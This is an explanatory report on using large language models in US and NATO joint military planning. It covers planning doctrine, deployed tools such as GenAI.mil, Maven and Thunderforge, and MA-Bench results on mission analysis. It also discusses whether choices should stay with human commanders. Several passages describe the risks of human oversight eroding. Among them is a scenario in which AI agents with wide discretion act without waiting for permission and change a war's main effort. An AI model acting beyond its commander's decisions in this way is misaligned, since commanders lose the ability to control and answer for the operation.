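# Large language models in joint military planning: where they help and where human judgement must decide

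## How joint plans are made, and where language models have entered

In joint planning, a military headquarters turns political and strategic direction into a plan that the army, navy, air force and other services can carry out together. Much of this work is reading and writing documents, so armed forces have begun to use large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. How much the models help varies with the stage of planning and the level of command.

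### Commander, staff and levels of command

A joint headquarters commands forces from more than one service. Some headquarters are permanent, such as the US Indo-Pacific Command, while others exist for one operation and close when it ends. One officer, the commander, makes the decisions and is accountable for them. The staff gathers information, works out options and writes estimates, briefings and orders. In US and NATO headquarters, the staff is divided into numbered sections labelled J for "joint": J2 handles intelligence, J3 current operations, J4 logistics and J5 plans.

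For a particular problem, the staff forms a planning team from these sections. The US manual for this work is *JP 5-0*, in an edition dated December 2020 (Simons Center, *Joint Publication 5-0 updated*). It states that "Commanders own the planning process". NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5, 2026) divides the work in the same way. The commander is responsible for the plan and the operation, and must be able to stand back from the detail to set objectives and priorities. The staff does the detailed planning. Under this division, nearly everything a language model can produce in a headquarters, from a summary to a draft order, is staff work. It is harder to determine how far such products shape the commander's decision.

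Armed forces sort command into three levels. At the strategic level, governments and the most senior headquarters decide a mission's purpose and resources. At the tactical level, ships, brigades and squadrons fight battles and carry out tasks. At the operational level, which links the two, a headquarters arranges battles, movements and supply into a campaign that serves the strategic objective. In NATO, the North Atlantic Council, the allies' political body, directs SHAPE, the military-strategic headquarters in Belgium. SHAPE gives tasks to a joint force command, which plans at the operational level and guides the component headquarters below it, which NATO counts as tactical. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, adds that an operational headquarters works with other state and non-state actors as well as with the levels above and below it.

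A language model that does well in a battalion headquarters could do badly in a theatre headquarters, so anyone reading a test result needs to know the level of command at which it was obtained. A battalion staff planning tomorrow's attack works largely from terrain, weapon ranges and known units, while a theatre staff has to consider port agreements, allied politics and what an opposing government may do next month. Much of the testing so far has taken place in tactical headquarters and schools.

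Headquarters also want to plan quickly because any time they save goes to the levels below them. When headquarters plan one after another, NATO advises each to use no more than a third of the time available, so that those below it can plan and prepare too. If ships must sail in 72 hours, the joint headquarters can use up to 24. That leaves 48 hours for the naval headquarters under it, which can use up to 16 of them.

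### A relief operation to an island

In a hypothetical operation, a joint force must deliver 12,000 tonnes of relief supplies within 10 days to an island 480 nautical miles away. It has four ships that carry 1,500 tonnes each, and an opponent threatens the sea lane.

The schedule is tight. The four ships together carry 6,000 tonnes, so each must deliver two full loads to reach 12,000 tonnes, with no spare capacity. Each ship crosses the lane at least three times (out, back and out again), a distance of 1,440 nautical miles. At 12 knots (nautical miles an hour), that takes 120 hours, half of the ten days. At 8 knots, it takes seven and a half days. Unloading, reloading and waiting for escorts must fit into the remaining time. The case doesn't give the ships' speed, the unloading rate or the harbour's depth, which a real staff would have to find out.

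Joint planning involves all three levels of command. In a relief operation, for example, the strategic decision is whether to send ships past a hostile force at all. The operational decision is how to combine ships, escorts, aircraft and port teams over ten days. The tactical decision is how an escort's captain responds to an approaching patrol boat.

### The seven steps

US and NATO planners both work through seven steps, and their lists nearly match.

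| US step (*JP 5-0*) | NATO step (AJP-5) | What exists at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Planning initiation | Planning initiation | First guidance and a warning order |
| Mission analysis | Mission analysis | A restated mission and the commander's initial intent |
| Course-of-action development | Courses of action development | Several options that have passed a first check |
| Course-of-action analysis and wargaming | Courses of action analysis | Refined options, with known weaknesses |
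| Course-of-action comparison | Courses of action validation and comparison | A staff recommendation |
| Course-of-action approval | Commander's course of action decision | One chosen option and a refined intent |
| Plan or order development | Operation plan development | The plan or order |

Planning starts when a higher authority gives the headquarters a problem, here a government's order to supply the island. The staff works out how much time it has. The commander issues first guidance and a warning order, which lets crews and port units begin to prepare. Mission analysis then establishes what the force must do, the limits on how it can act, and the facts and assumptions behind the plan. During this step, the staff should notice that there is no spare load. The commander checks the analysis and takes responsibility for the mission, which the staff has summarized as who, what, when, where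 and why. The commander's intent accompanies the mission as a short statement of the operation's purpose, the end state wanted and the risk accepted.

A course of action is one possible way to accomplish the mission, described in enough detail for others to test and compare it. For the island, one course might be to send all four ships together in an escorted convoy, twice. Another might be to let each ship sail as soon as it is loaded, which saves waiting but spreads the escorts thinly. NATO has its planners work out the opponent's options before their own, and put each of their own through five tests of viability. The staff then wargames the remaining options, playing each one move by move against the opponent's likely responses to find its weaknesses. It then compares all the options using the same criteria and weights, and recommends one.

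Under AJP-5, the commander may accept an option, accept it with changes, merge several, or tell the staff to develop a new one, and should explain the choice and its risks. The staff writes the full plan only after this decision. NATO staffs first write a concept of operations, which briefly sets out what the commander intends to do and how, and then an operation plan with the same structure and much more detail. Alliance planning is more complicated because member nations decide which forces to contribute and may attach caveats, which restrict how a NATO commander can use their troops.

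Staffs track the operation after completing the seven steps, and use what they learn to revise the plan. *JP 5-0* describes planning as "recursive" because a problem that appears late can force changes to earlier work. During execution, each staff section keeps a running estimate, which is a continuously updated assessment of the situation in its own field. NATO staffs may restart planning when the mission or the planning assumptions change significantly. For example, if the island's only large crane breaks on day three, the assumed unloading rate no longer holds, and the staff may have to return to mission analysis or to an option the commander turned down.

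Errors also carry over from one planning step to the next. If the staff starts with a wrong unloading rate, that number goes into every option, every wargame and the final order, and perhaps nobody notices until ships are queuing outside the harbour. A tool that speeds up an early step can therefore improve or damage the later ones.

### How a language model produces text

A large language model is a program that calculates which text is likely to come next. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From everything written so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these step-by-step probabilities:

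P(t₁, t₂, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Here t₁ is the first token, t₂ is the second, and the bar means "given". After the words "The convoy will sail at", a model might give "dawn" a probability of 0.4, "noon" 0.1 and "banana" nearly 0.

The probabilities come from training. Developers adjust the model's billions of internal numbers until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next in an enormous body of text. They then train it further on sample answers, people's ratings of its answers, and problems whose solutions a computer can check, such as mathematics and code. Because of this later training, a modern model follows instructions and can work through a problem at length before answering.

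None of this guarantees that a finished sentence is true. A model asked for the depth of a harbour that many of its training texts describe will probably give the right figure. If none of them describes the harbour, the same calculation can still produce a plausible number, to one decimal place. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. Good prose is no sign of good information, because a model's fluency comes from patterns across all the text it has processed, while its accuracy about one harbour depends on a few documents or none. Developers can train models to admit ignorance more often, but training that rewards right answers and gives no credit for "I don't know" encourages them to guess.

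Language models can also make mistakes without hallucinating. A model may correctly copy an outdated figure from an old document, or write a draft plan that contains no false sentences but omits a limit that higher headquarters imposed.

Retrieval solves part of the problem. Before the model writes, software searches a collection of documents, such as port surveys and directives that a planner has uploaded, and puts the most relevant passages into the prompt. The model can then use facts that were not in its training text, and the planner can check the answer against the passages. Retrieval fails when the search returns the wrong passage or a superseded version, and the model may still misstate the right one.

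An agent is a language model connected to tools and data so that it can carry out several steps by itself. The model writes a command, other software runs it and adds the result to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. Asked for a sailing timetable, an agent might query a database for the four ships' speeds, run a program that computes passage times, and draft the table. The more steps there are, the more likely an error becomes. If each of twenty steps had a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others, the whole chain would be right only about 67% of the time. The actual rate can be higher, because a tool may expose a mistake that the model can then correct.

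### The tools in use at the end of 2026

GenAI.mil is the Pentagon's general-purpose platform for language models. It opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon added military versions of ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. Users can chat, upload files and have the model retrieve material from their own documents, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026). They can also build agents, and the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, counted hundreds of thousands of them in the platform's first six months.

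The platform has many users, but official counts differ. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said in September that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million people had used the platform and about half a million did so nearly every day. A day later, Graham (2026) reported a higher official figure in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, which is hard to reconcile with only 1.7 million people having ever used it.

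Wide military use of language models is weak evidence that joint planners use them. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, quotes a Pentagon release that lists planning and logistics among the jobs for the military ChatGPT, but as unclassified work, and detailed war plans are normally secret. In September, Mazol still described putting the leading commercial models on the Pentagon's secret and top-secret networks as a future step. Computing power is also an obstacle. Mazol told the same conference that the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on classified data.

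The Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir, combines data and intelligence from many separate systems for commanders and speeds up targeting (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). It is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision that a person is supposed to make. The number of US users grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, during the war with Iran. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*). In October the Marine Corps opened it to all its commands (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). Maven can run many kinds of AI, so its success is not necessarily a success for language models.

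NATO has its own version of the Maven Smart System, which NATO's *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025) calls the alliance's first AI-enabled command and control system for warfighting. NATO installed it at headquarters that plan at the operational and strategic levels. By March 2026 it was running at SHAPE and at the joint force command in Brunssum in the Netherlands, and the joint force command in Norfolk was next. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Norfolk's deputy commander, Vice Admiral James Morley, told Janes (2026). On 22 June 2026 the system reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability. It also has security accreditation for classified networks, and the officer in charge of the project said that headquarters could now use it for both exercises and missions, according to Rozouvan (2026) in *Maven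 Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*. About 550 people have used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, according to Military Strategy Magazine's *Strategy and AI, Part I* (2026). These reports show where the system is installed and what it is approved for, but not whether it has improved any plan.

NATO had issued the new AJP-5 five days before that milestone. Its annex on future planning considerations mentions AI three times. Under both information and strategic communications, it tells planners, in the same words, to consider where and how far to use AI and machine learning to inform decisions with data. Under targeting, it tells them to consider AI support for choosing targets. The annex does not mention language models, nor does it advise which of the seven steps might use AI or who should check the output.

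Thunderforge is the only one of the three US projects aimed directly at joint planning. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI in March 2025. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the system would combine Scale AI's agents with a software platform from Anduril and language models from Microsoft, and that the Indo-Pacific and European commands would get it first. Defense One (2025) quoted the unit's stated purposes for the system: "campaign development, theater-wide resource allocation, and strategic assessment". Within the seven-step process, the agents would run wargames and refine proposed courses of action, according to the contract announcement quoted by MeriTalk. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the Indo-Pacific Command was about to try Thunderforge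 in Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise in which its staff plans and fights against a simulated enemy.

The performance figure attached to Thunderforge comes from promotional material and should be treated with care. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises an item in the trade outlet Breaking Defense that promotes an eBook by Scale AI. According to the summary, planning teams completed mission analysis 36% faster than control groups, with output of equal or higher quality. The tester is identified only as "a leading defense research organization". An advertisement for the same eBook, Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, applies the figure to all "strategic and operational planning time". But mission analysis is only one of seven planning steps. If it takes up a quarter of a headquarters' planning time, a 36% saving there shortens the whole process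 by 9%.

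## What counts as human judgement in planning

In planning doctrine, the commander's judgement covers a small set of choices: how to frame the problem, what the operation is for and how it should end, which effort gets priority, and how much risk to accept. NATO uses the word more broadly when it describes operational art, the skill of arranging forces and battles to reach strategic objectives, as planning method combined with the experience, creativity and judgement of commanders and their staffs. In that sense, nearly everyone in a headquarters uses judgement, including a logistics officer guessing how fast a tired port crew can unload a ship.

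NATO reserves a narrower set of decisions for the commander. The commander sets the criteria the staff will use to compare options, states an attitude to risk, and decides which precautions go into the plan. When choosing a course of action, the commander adds a "personal estimate, experience and judgement" to the staff's recommendation.

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, three US Army captains writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, take a similar view, based on the army's planning manual. The commander frames the problem, defines the end state, develops the broad approach, selects the decisive operation (the action that directly accomplishes the mission) and accepts risk. The staff does the supporting work. The captains list the functions they consider "nondelegable to machines": determining the commander's intent, selecting the decisive operation, authorising fires (strikes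 by artillery, missiles or aircraft), accepting risk and signing orders. The list mixes choices, such as accepting risk, with formalities, such as signing orders. A signature only records a choice, and an officer can sign an order without having decided much.

Identifying a risk is different from accepting it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary* makes commanders and planners jointly responsible for identifying risks, so a model can help planners find them without taking over the commander's decision to accept them. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Electronic Library* has described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgement "paramount in all situations". A commander who follows doctrine is therefore still making a choice, and cannot use the doctrine as an excuse if the result is a disaster.

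### Labour, approval and presence

Staff work can be difficult, and much of it takes years to learn. But once someone has set the aims, some answers are better than others, and a second person can check them. For example, a planner can use facts about the ship and the harbour to work out whether a loaded ship can enter the island's harbour. Deciding whether its crew should cross a dangerous sea lane to deliver food two days sooner also requires someone to judge how much risk to the crew the earlier delivery justifies.

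Approval is harder to classify. A commander who reads the options, understands the downsides of each and rejects one has exercised judgement, even if other people wrote every word. Initialling a long annex late at night, with little attention to its contents, probably doesn't count.

The phrase "human in the loop" sets an even weaker standard, because it means only that a person has some place in the process. *Losing the Loop*, an essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, argues that people doubt their tools less and rely on them more as the tools improve, which blurs what human involvement requires. James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, gives an extreme case in *Humanity's Last Order* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Early in the Gaza conflict, Israeli commanders reportedly had only 20 seconds to decide whether to attack a target that an AI system called Lavender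 had identified. Targeting runs much faster than joint planning, but a planner with 200 pages to approve by morning could end up in much the same position.

### The argument for keeping some choices with a person

The case for reserving these decisions runs as follows:

1. Some planning choices trade values and risks against each other, and the facts do not settle them.
2. Someone who can answer for such a choice must make it.
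3. A language model cannot answer for a choice.
4. Therefore a person must make it.

History seems to support premise 1. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, describes how US forces in Vietnam measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and even an honest count couldn't measure the enemy's determination. A later study by General Douglas Kinnard found that only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. Gallitelli also cites a 1988 US congressional publication, which concluded that leadership, morale and tactical competence affect a battle but are hard to quantify.

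This evidence shows that war is hard to predict, which does not establish Premise 1. Morale is difficult to measure, but it is still a fact about soldiers, and if prediction were the only problem, a better predictor would solve it. Gallitelli accepts that numbers can be useful, and cites an analysis of 752 battles in support of force ratios and casualty estimates. Supporting Premise 1 requires a case in which the prediction is perfect and the choice remains open.

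The island operation can supply one. Suppose the staff knows that an escorted convoy would finish the job on day ten with a 2% chance of losing a ship, and that letting each ship sail when loaded would finish it on day eight with a 10% chance. Let D stand for how bad a two-day delay would be for the islanders, and L for how bad it would be to lose a ship with its crew and cargo. Separate sailings are the better choice only if

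D > (0.10 − 0.02) × L, which means L < 12.5 × D.

The staff can get the 0.08 from research, but they can't get the ratio of L to D from a survey of the harbour, and two careful commanders with the same facts could choose differently. So premise 1 holds for accepting risk. It holds less often for choosing the main effort, which may depend mostly on what will work. If only one port can take the ships, for example, the commander has little choice about the main effort.

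A model may weigh risks more consistently than a person. A commander might accept eight extra points of risk on Monday and refuse five on Thursday for the same gain. Software with a fixed ratio of risk to gain would not do that, and it could point out when a commander had. This is a good reason to automate the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the ratio. If nobody does, a language model will recommend an option anyway, and its recommendation will imply a ratio that came from its training, not from the chain of command. Commanders cannot always state their ratio in advance. NATO sensibly lets them change the selection criteria after seeing the first draft options, since people often discover what they would give up only when they compare actual options.

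One objection to Premise 2 is that answerable people plan badly. The men who chose the body count were answerable, and Gallitelli notes that many observers found the regrets of Robert McNamara, the defence secretary at the time, late and partial. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97% were viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of theirs were viable. If machine plans would lose fewer ships, insisting on a human decision seems to put crews at needless risk.

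The Nellis result concerned viability, which meant whether a plan could work with the available fuel and forces. Checking that is staff work under any definition. The test didn't measure whether people are worse than a machine at weighing delay against danger, and it is hard to see what would count as a correct answer in such a test.

A related doubt is whether human-machine teams perform better than people or machines alone. An essay in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, sets out the usual argument that people and machines each have abilities the other lacks, that their combined abilities exceed either set alone, and that the team will therefore outperform both. The essay questions the last step, because adding people to a system that runs at machine speed may make it work worse. This objection is reasonable, since abilities can interfere with each other. But premise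 2 rests on what a commander owes to the sailors who must go and to the government that sent them, not on better performance. Anyone who defends it should therefore be ready to give up some performance, and ought to be able to say how much.

Premise 2 also leaves out an assumption. A dog's owner answers for a bite without having decided on it, and a defence ministry could answer in the same way for whatever its software selected. To rule this out, the argument must also require that the person who answers for a choice is the person who weighed it. NATO's advice that commanders explain their choices suggests a reason for this requirement, since a dog's owner can pay for a bite but can't give reasons for it.

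Premise 3 looks the safest. A model can write an explanation on request, perhaps a better one than the commander's, but nobody can relieve it of command and it loses nothing if the operation fails. The premise seems to hold even when judgement is shared, because staffs have divided their thinking among dozens of people for two centuries and armies have still named one officer to answer for the result. Pfaff (2026), in *From Reliability to Fit*, wants armed forces to look beyond the reliability of the model to the "cognitive fit" of the whole human-machine team. That is useful advice for designing a headquarters, but it does not remove the need for one officer to be accountable.

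The conclusion requires a person to make the choice, but not necessarily to write it down. NATO staffs already help word the commander's refined intent. Approving a text that someone or something else wrote can be enough if the officer knows what the choice gives up and could realistically have chosen otherwise. A commander who can explain the trade-off without consulting the document probably meets the first condition. The captains at the Modern War Institute take a similar view, despite their list. They advise other brigades to prohibit AI authorship of the commander's intent "without explicit human validation", which seems to allow it with validation.

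### Three ways to divide the work

Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie would confine AI to supporting the staff. In a brigade training exercise, they used it to extract tasks, format orders and generate awkward questions, but the plans officer built the concepts by hand, at the map, with the commander and the operations officer. Under this arrangement, a section chief can catch the model's mistakes, and the hours saved go to thinking about the fight. It also follows the division between commander and staff, which officers already know.

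Work delegated to a tool can still affect the judgements reserved for people, however. If a tool extracts the constraints from a higher headquarters' order and misses one, that constraint is unlikely to come up when the staff discuss the plan, and the commander will frame the problem without it. A brigade commander may know the ground well enough to notice the omission, but a theatre commander, who depends on the staff for a picture of a dozen ports and governments, is less likely to.

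Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) argue in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* that deferring to AI gradually erodes what the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz called *coup d'œil*, the ability to take in a whole situation quickly. They believe this ability develops through practice. If they are right, majors also learn to command by doing staff work, and a headquarters that hands over all its drudgery could have too few officers with sound judgement fifteen years later. No one knows how much of this work an officer needs to do to develop that judgement.

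Richards and Arrington would go further and shrink the staff. They argue that staffs exist because no commander can absorb all the information a decision needs, and that AI can now do much of the work of processing it. They would cut the part of the headquarters that produces information, especially intelligence synthesis and running estimates, and leave largely intact the part that coordinates the information and is accountable for it. The staff would then have fewer officers, each with more expertise.

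A smaller headquarters can also disperse more easily and give off fewer signals. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, emphasises this because China plans to disrupt American decision-making with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes, and large central staffs are vulnerable to all three. An international relations scholar argues in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that headquarters have grown so large that extra people mostly add coordination problems, and that AI agents would make command posts smaller and more resilient.

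Richards and Arrington are less sure about resilience. Spare people help a headquarters survive a cut network link or the loss of a section chief. Suppose each officer has a one-in-ten chance of being out of action, independently of the others. A section of two would then be empty one time in a hundred, and a section of six one time in a million. But a missile that hits the tent removes all six together, so the section's survival then depends on whether the enemy finds the tent. A smaller staff is harder to find but less able to absorb losses, and which matters more depends on the war. The captains add that a staff unable to plan without its tools has become dependent on them.

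A cut in staff also removes people who might have told the commander that an estimate looked wrong. The Nellis result can't show how much this matters because, as Richards and Arrington point out, it came from a two-week trial with data a vendor had already cleaned and organised. One operator called the output an "80 percent solution" that experienced planners still had to finish. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to designate one headquarters as a testbed before anyone redesigns the rest, which seems the right order.

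Lacey thinks the fighting will leave no time for human decisions. His argument assumes artificial general intelligence, AI that performs every cognitive task at least as well as people. He argues that in the first decisive battles between two forces with such systems, the side that waits for a human decision will lose, so the commander must settle everything beforehand in an intent, "humanity's last order", that may run to tens of thousands of pages. He would still leave the decision to start the war to humans, because false alarms have nearly caused nuclear wars before, but defences would respond to an attack without waiting for permission.

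In its strongest form, this proposal moves human judgement earlier and makes it more demanding. Lacey wants staff officers to understand war in more detail than any earlier staff, because nobody will be able to learn during the battle. He also recognises that past plans could leave moral limits unstated because commanders would supply them, but the new intent would have to state them. Commanders already delegate in a similar way. The Joint Staff J7, the Pentagon directorate for joint training, recommends orders that give subordinates the intent and guidance on risk and let them choose the method. Nichols (2026), in *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, wants officers to command AI agents on the same principle. He runs dozens of agents that keep working within his intent when he is unreachable.

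But a human subordinate can answer for what follows, and can notice that the intent no longer fits the situation. Lacey's agents would have very wide discretion. In his scenario, if losses in the Taiwan Strait are heavy enough, they may abandon operations there and look for better opportunities elsewhere. That would change the main effort in the middle of a war, and perhaps the war aims. To decide this in advance, the commander would have to set something like the ratio of L to D for every such contingency. Probably no one could keep tens of thousands of pages of these trade-offs in mind. More likely the commander would approve a document that teams of people and AI had written, which would repeat the problem of the midnight signature on a larger scale.

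Lacey's claim about speed is also less certain than he makes it sound. He concedes that the systems may be brittle and collapse when they meet something outside their training data, in which case the side able to pause would have the advantage. *Decision Advantage in Cognitive Warfare*, an essay from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, predicts that advantage in command will come less from speeding up single decisions than from keeping people and machines aligned with the commander's intent. No war between such forces has tested either view. In any case, Lacey's argument concerns the opening battles, and a joint staff with ten days to supply an island has time to consult its commander.

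### Hard cases

Suppose the relief commander says, "Get the food ashore by day ten, and I don't want to lose a ship doing it." A model turns the recording into a statement of intent: deliver 12,000 tonnes within ten days, accepting moderate risk to shipping. The draft looks faithful, but the commander didn't rank the two wishes, and accepting moderate risk puts the deadline ahead of the ships. The decision about risk is the commander's only if the commander notices the word "moderate" and decides whether to keep it; otherwise the force will sail with a level of risk that no one chose.

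Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie say that when their tool drafted an order from a spoken briefing, it preserved what their plans officer had said. That may well be true for a scheme full of routes and timings. Commander's intent is easier to distort because it is short and the decision often depends on its vague words. A human aide could distort it too, but a good aide would ask which aim had priority. A model can also ask, if someone has set it up to do so.

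In another headquarters, the commander picks from three options, all written by one model. This is a real but limited choice, since the options may differ in danger and delay, and human staffs also limit what a commander can choose from. But the three options may resemble each other in ways that nobody notices. Three planners from the navy, the air force and the logistics branch will probably disagree about what the problem is, while three drafts from one model may share the same blind spot. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat call this algorithmic monoculture, the loss of the variety in thinking that lets one person spot what a shared model misses. The commander's pick counts as judgement if the commander framed the problem first, set the criteria, and can demand a fourth option while there is still time to use it, which is unlikely an hour before the order must go out.

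The worst case is a model that drops an option without anyone noticing. Suppose the force could wait two days for more escorts and ask the government to extend the deadline. The model treats the deadline as fixed, discards this option and lists three others. Someone, probably in the capital, should have decided whether the deadline could move, but the question never came up. NATO's staffs show their tentative options to the commander early, so that the commander can rule some out or add others, but this check comes too late for an option the model dropped before the briefing.

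Human planners also drop options, and sometimes forget that they did. With software, a headquarters can at least require a list of every option the model produced and rejected, with the reason for each. To catch options the model never produced, the easiest precaution is to have two or three planners write down their own ideas before anyone reads the model's.

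## Mission analysis: tasks, facts and assumptions

During mission analysis, a staff decides what its orders require and what it can treat as true. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first step in which the staff makes its own judgements.

Suppose the government's order for the island reads as follows:

> Deliver 12,000 tonnes of relief supplies to the island within ten days. Protect the ships from attack. Do not enter the opponent's territorial waters. Ships will unload at the main port.

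From these four sentences and its other documents, the staff works out the products below.

| Product | What it is | In the island operation |
|---|---|---|
| Specified task | A task the order states | Deliver the supplies; protect the ships |
| Implied task | An unstated task that the stated ones require | Reload the ships for a second trip |
| Essential task | A task the force must complete for the mission to succeed | Deliver the supplies |
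| Constraint | Something the force must do | Finish within ten days |
| Restraint | Something the force must not do | Enter the opponent's waters |
| Fact | A statement the staff has good evidence for | Each ship carries 1,500 tonnes |
| Assumption | An unconfirmed statement the staff needs in order to go on planning | The main port can unload the ships in time |
| Risk | A possible harm to the mission or the force | The loss of one ship leaves the delivery short |
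| Mission statement | Who, what, when, where and why | The joint force delivers 12,000 tonnes of supplies to the island within ten days to keep the islanders fed |

Planners group constraints and restraints as limitations. They also list what the commander still needs to know before deciding, such as where the opponent keeps its patrol boats.

The order never gives a purpose, so "to keep the islanders fed" in the table's mission statement is the staff's inference, and it affects which task is essential. If the government only wants to feed people, an airlift would do as well as a convoy, but if it also wants to show that the opponent can't close the sea lane, an airlift would fail even if it fed everyone on the island. A model can flag the missing purpose and draft a mission statement for each reading, but the commander has to ask which one the government meant because the model can't determine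 that.

### When an assumption becomes a fact

Assumptions and supposed facts can both turn out to be true or false, but in practice they lead to different work. If the staff lists "the port can unload the ships" as an assumption, someone has to check it, someone has to prepare a fallback, and the commander has to know that the plan depends on it. If the staff lists it as a fact, probably none of this happens.

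The mistake is easy to make with the island order. "Ships will unload at the main port" is an instruction that makes sense only if the port works. A model asked for the known facts might write, "The main port is available for unloading," although nobody has said that it is. Whoever drafted the order may have relied on a survey from before the crisis.

A planner can make the assumption easier to check by putting a number on it. Ships that leave at once and sail at 12 knots arrive after 40 hours. That leaves 200 of the 240 hours for unloading, so the port must average at least

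12,000 ÷ (240 − 40) = 60 tonnes an hour,

day and night, until the deadline. If it can manage only 40, no more than 8,000 tonnes will be ashore by day ten, a third less than the order requires. An escorted convoy would fail, and so would separate sailings. Neither wargaming nor comparing the two options would expose the problem if both relied on the same wrong rate. Inaccurate mission analysis makes flawed courses of action much likelier, according to *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026). Here it would make every course that uses the port flawed.

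A current model can do this arithmetic and may even suggest it. Whether the port can unload 60 tonnes an hour depends on its cranes, and if the documents don't answer that question, neither the model nor a staff officer can answer it from them. But the staff can telephone the harbour master or send a survey team, and the commander can decide to sail without knowing. An agent with access to recent imagery could do some of the checking, but a more capable model with no new source of evidence would still be guessing.

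### What models find and what they miss

MA-Bench is the most detailed public test of language models on mission analysis. It comes mainly from Scale AI, the company behind Thunderforge's agents. Planning experts invented ten crises and wrote ten to twelve staff documents for each, including unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures. They also wrote 1,257 pass/fail requirements for a good analysis. Each model read the documents for a crisis and wrote a brief of up to 3,000 words, which another model graded against the requirements. On a sample of verdicts, the grading model agreed with the majority of four trained planners 78% of the time.

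The best of the 20 models, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. Across the 16 models in the main comparison, briefs met 58% of the requirements that a single document stated outright, 49% of those that needed facts from several places, and 33% of those that the model had to infer. Scores by product ranged from 72% on constraints and restraints to 31% on the information the commander would need for later decisions. Models scored 55% on the mission statement, 49% on facts, 46% on risk, and about 42% on tasks and on assumptions.

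The benchmark's score for tasks looks poor for something models are supposed to do well, but it covers implied and essential tasks as well as specified ones. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* points out that software can extract specified tasks from the text of an order, and a brigade staff has used a model for this in training. Implied and essential tasks take more reasoning. For example, an order to seize an objective may imply that the force must first secure the road to it.

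Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues sorted the missed requirements by the grader's explanations and found that 60% were things the brief had left out, while less than 2% were incorrect or unsupported statements. In a scenario about protecting Cuban civilians, one document lists seven partner governments and what each might offer. A brief by Claude Opus 5 cites that passage three times but refers only to "willing regional partners". Checking the citations would reveal no error, but an officer who had to call the embassies would need to go back to the original document.

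The word limit explains some of this. Without it, GPT-6 Astra's score rose by about 0.08, on a scale where a perfect brief scores 1. Letting models reason for longer made little difference and didn't consistently help. Claude Fable 5.1's content filter also cut off nine of the model's 50 briefs mid-sentence, including all of those on one crisis.

The models also presented uncertain reports as facts, as they did with the island's port. In one scenario, an intelligence summary blames an Iranian proxy with only moderate confidence, and a brief loses marks if it treats this as confirmed. The planners had listed mistakes of this kind in advance, and the grading model found that briefs made 44% of those listed under known facts. This figure is less reliable than the others because the planners and the grading model agreed less often about such mistakes than about omissions. Part of the problem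 was that a "pass" on these items confusingly meant that the brief had made the mistake.

The benchmark shows that a well-written brief from a current model can lack a third or more of what experienced planners would expect to find in it. It does not show that a human staff does better. No planner wrote a brief for the benchmark, because writing one takes a team a week or more, and tired planners also leave things out. The models received all the documents in a single prompt, so a system that worked through them in stages might miss less.

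Models are safer as a source of questions than of finished lists. *How Large-Language Models Can Revolutionize Military Planning* (Jensen and Tadross, 2023) describes an early trial at the US Marine Corps' School of Advanced Warfighting. Students questioned Hermes, a model that Scale AI had loaded with doctrine, open-source intelligence and academic work on deterrence. They asked what a joint blockade was, how an adversary used its diesel submarines, and how a region's economies depended on each other. The organisers concluded that people were still responsible for trying to prove claims wrong.

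For the island, a planner could ask a model what would have to be true for the order to be achievable. Planners can dismiss a useless question on the resulting list in a minute, whereas a false entry under "facts" could make the operation fail. Models did badly on the commander's information needs, so this list will also have gaps, and planners should write their own first.

### How much time it saves

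At the US Army Command and General Staff College, 14 students carried out a mission analysis in the usual way while two others did it with AI agents. *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the college, reports that the larger group took about five hours, or roughly 70 hours of officers' time in total. The pair spent one hour setting up the agents and one generating the products, a total of four hours of officers' time.

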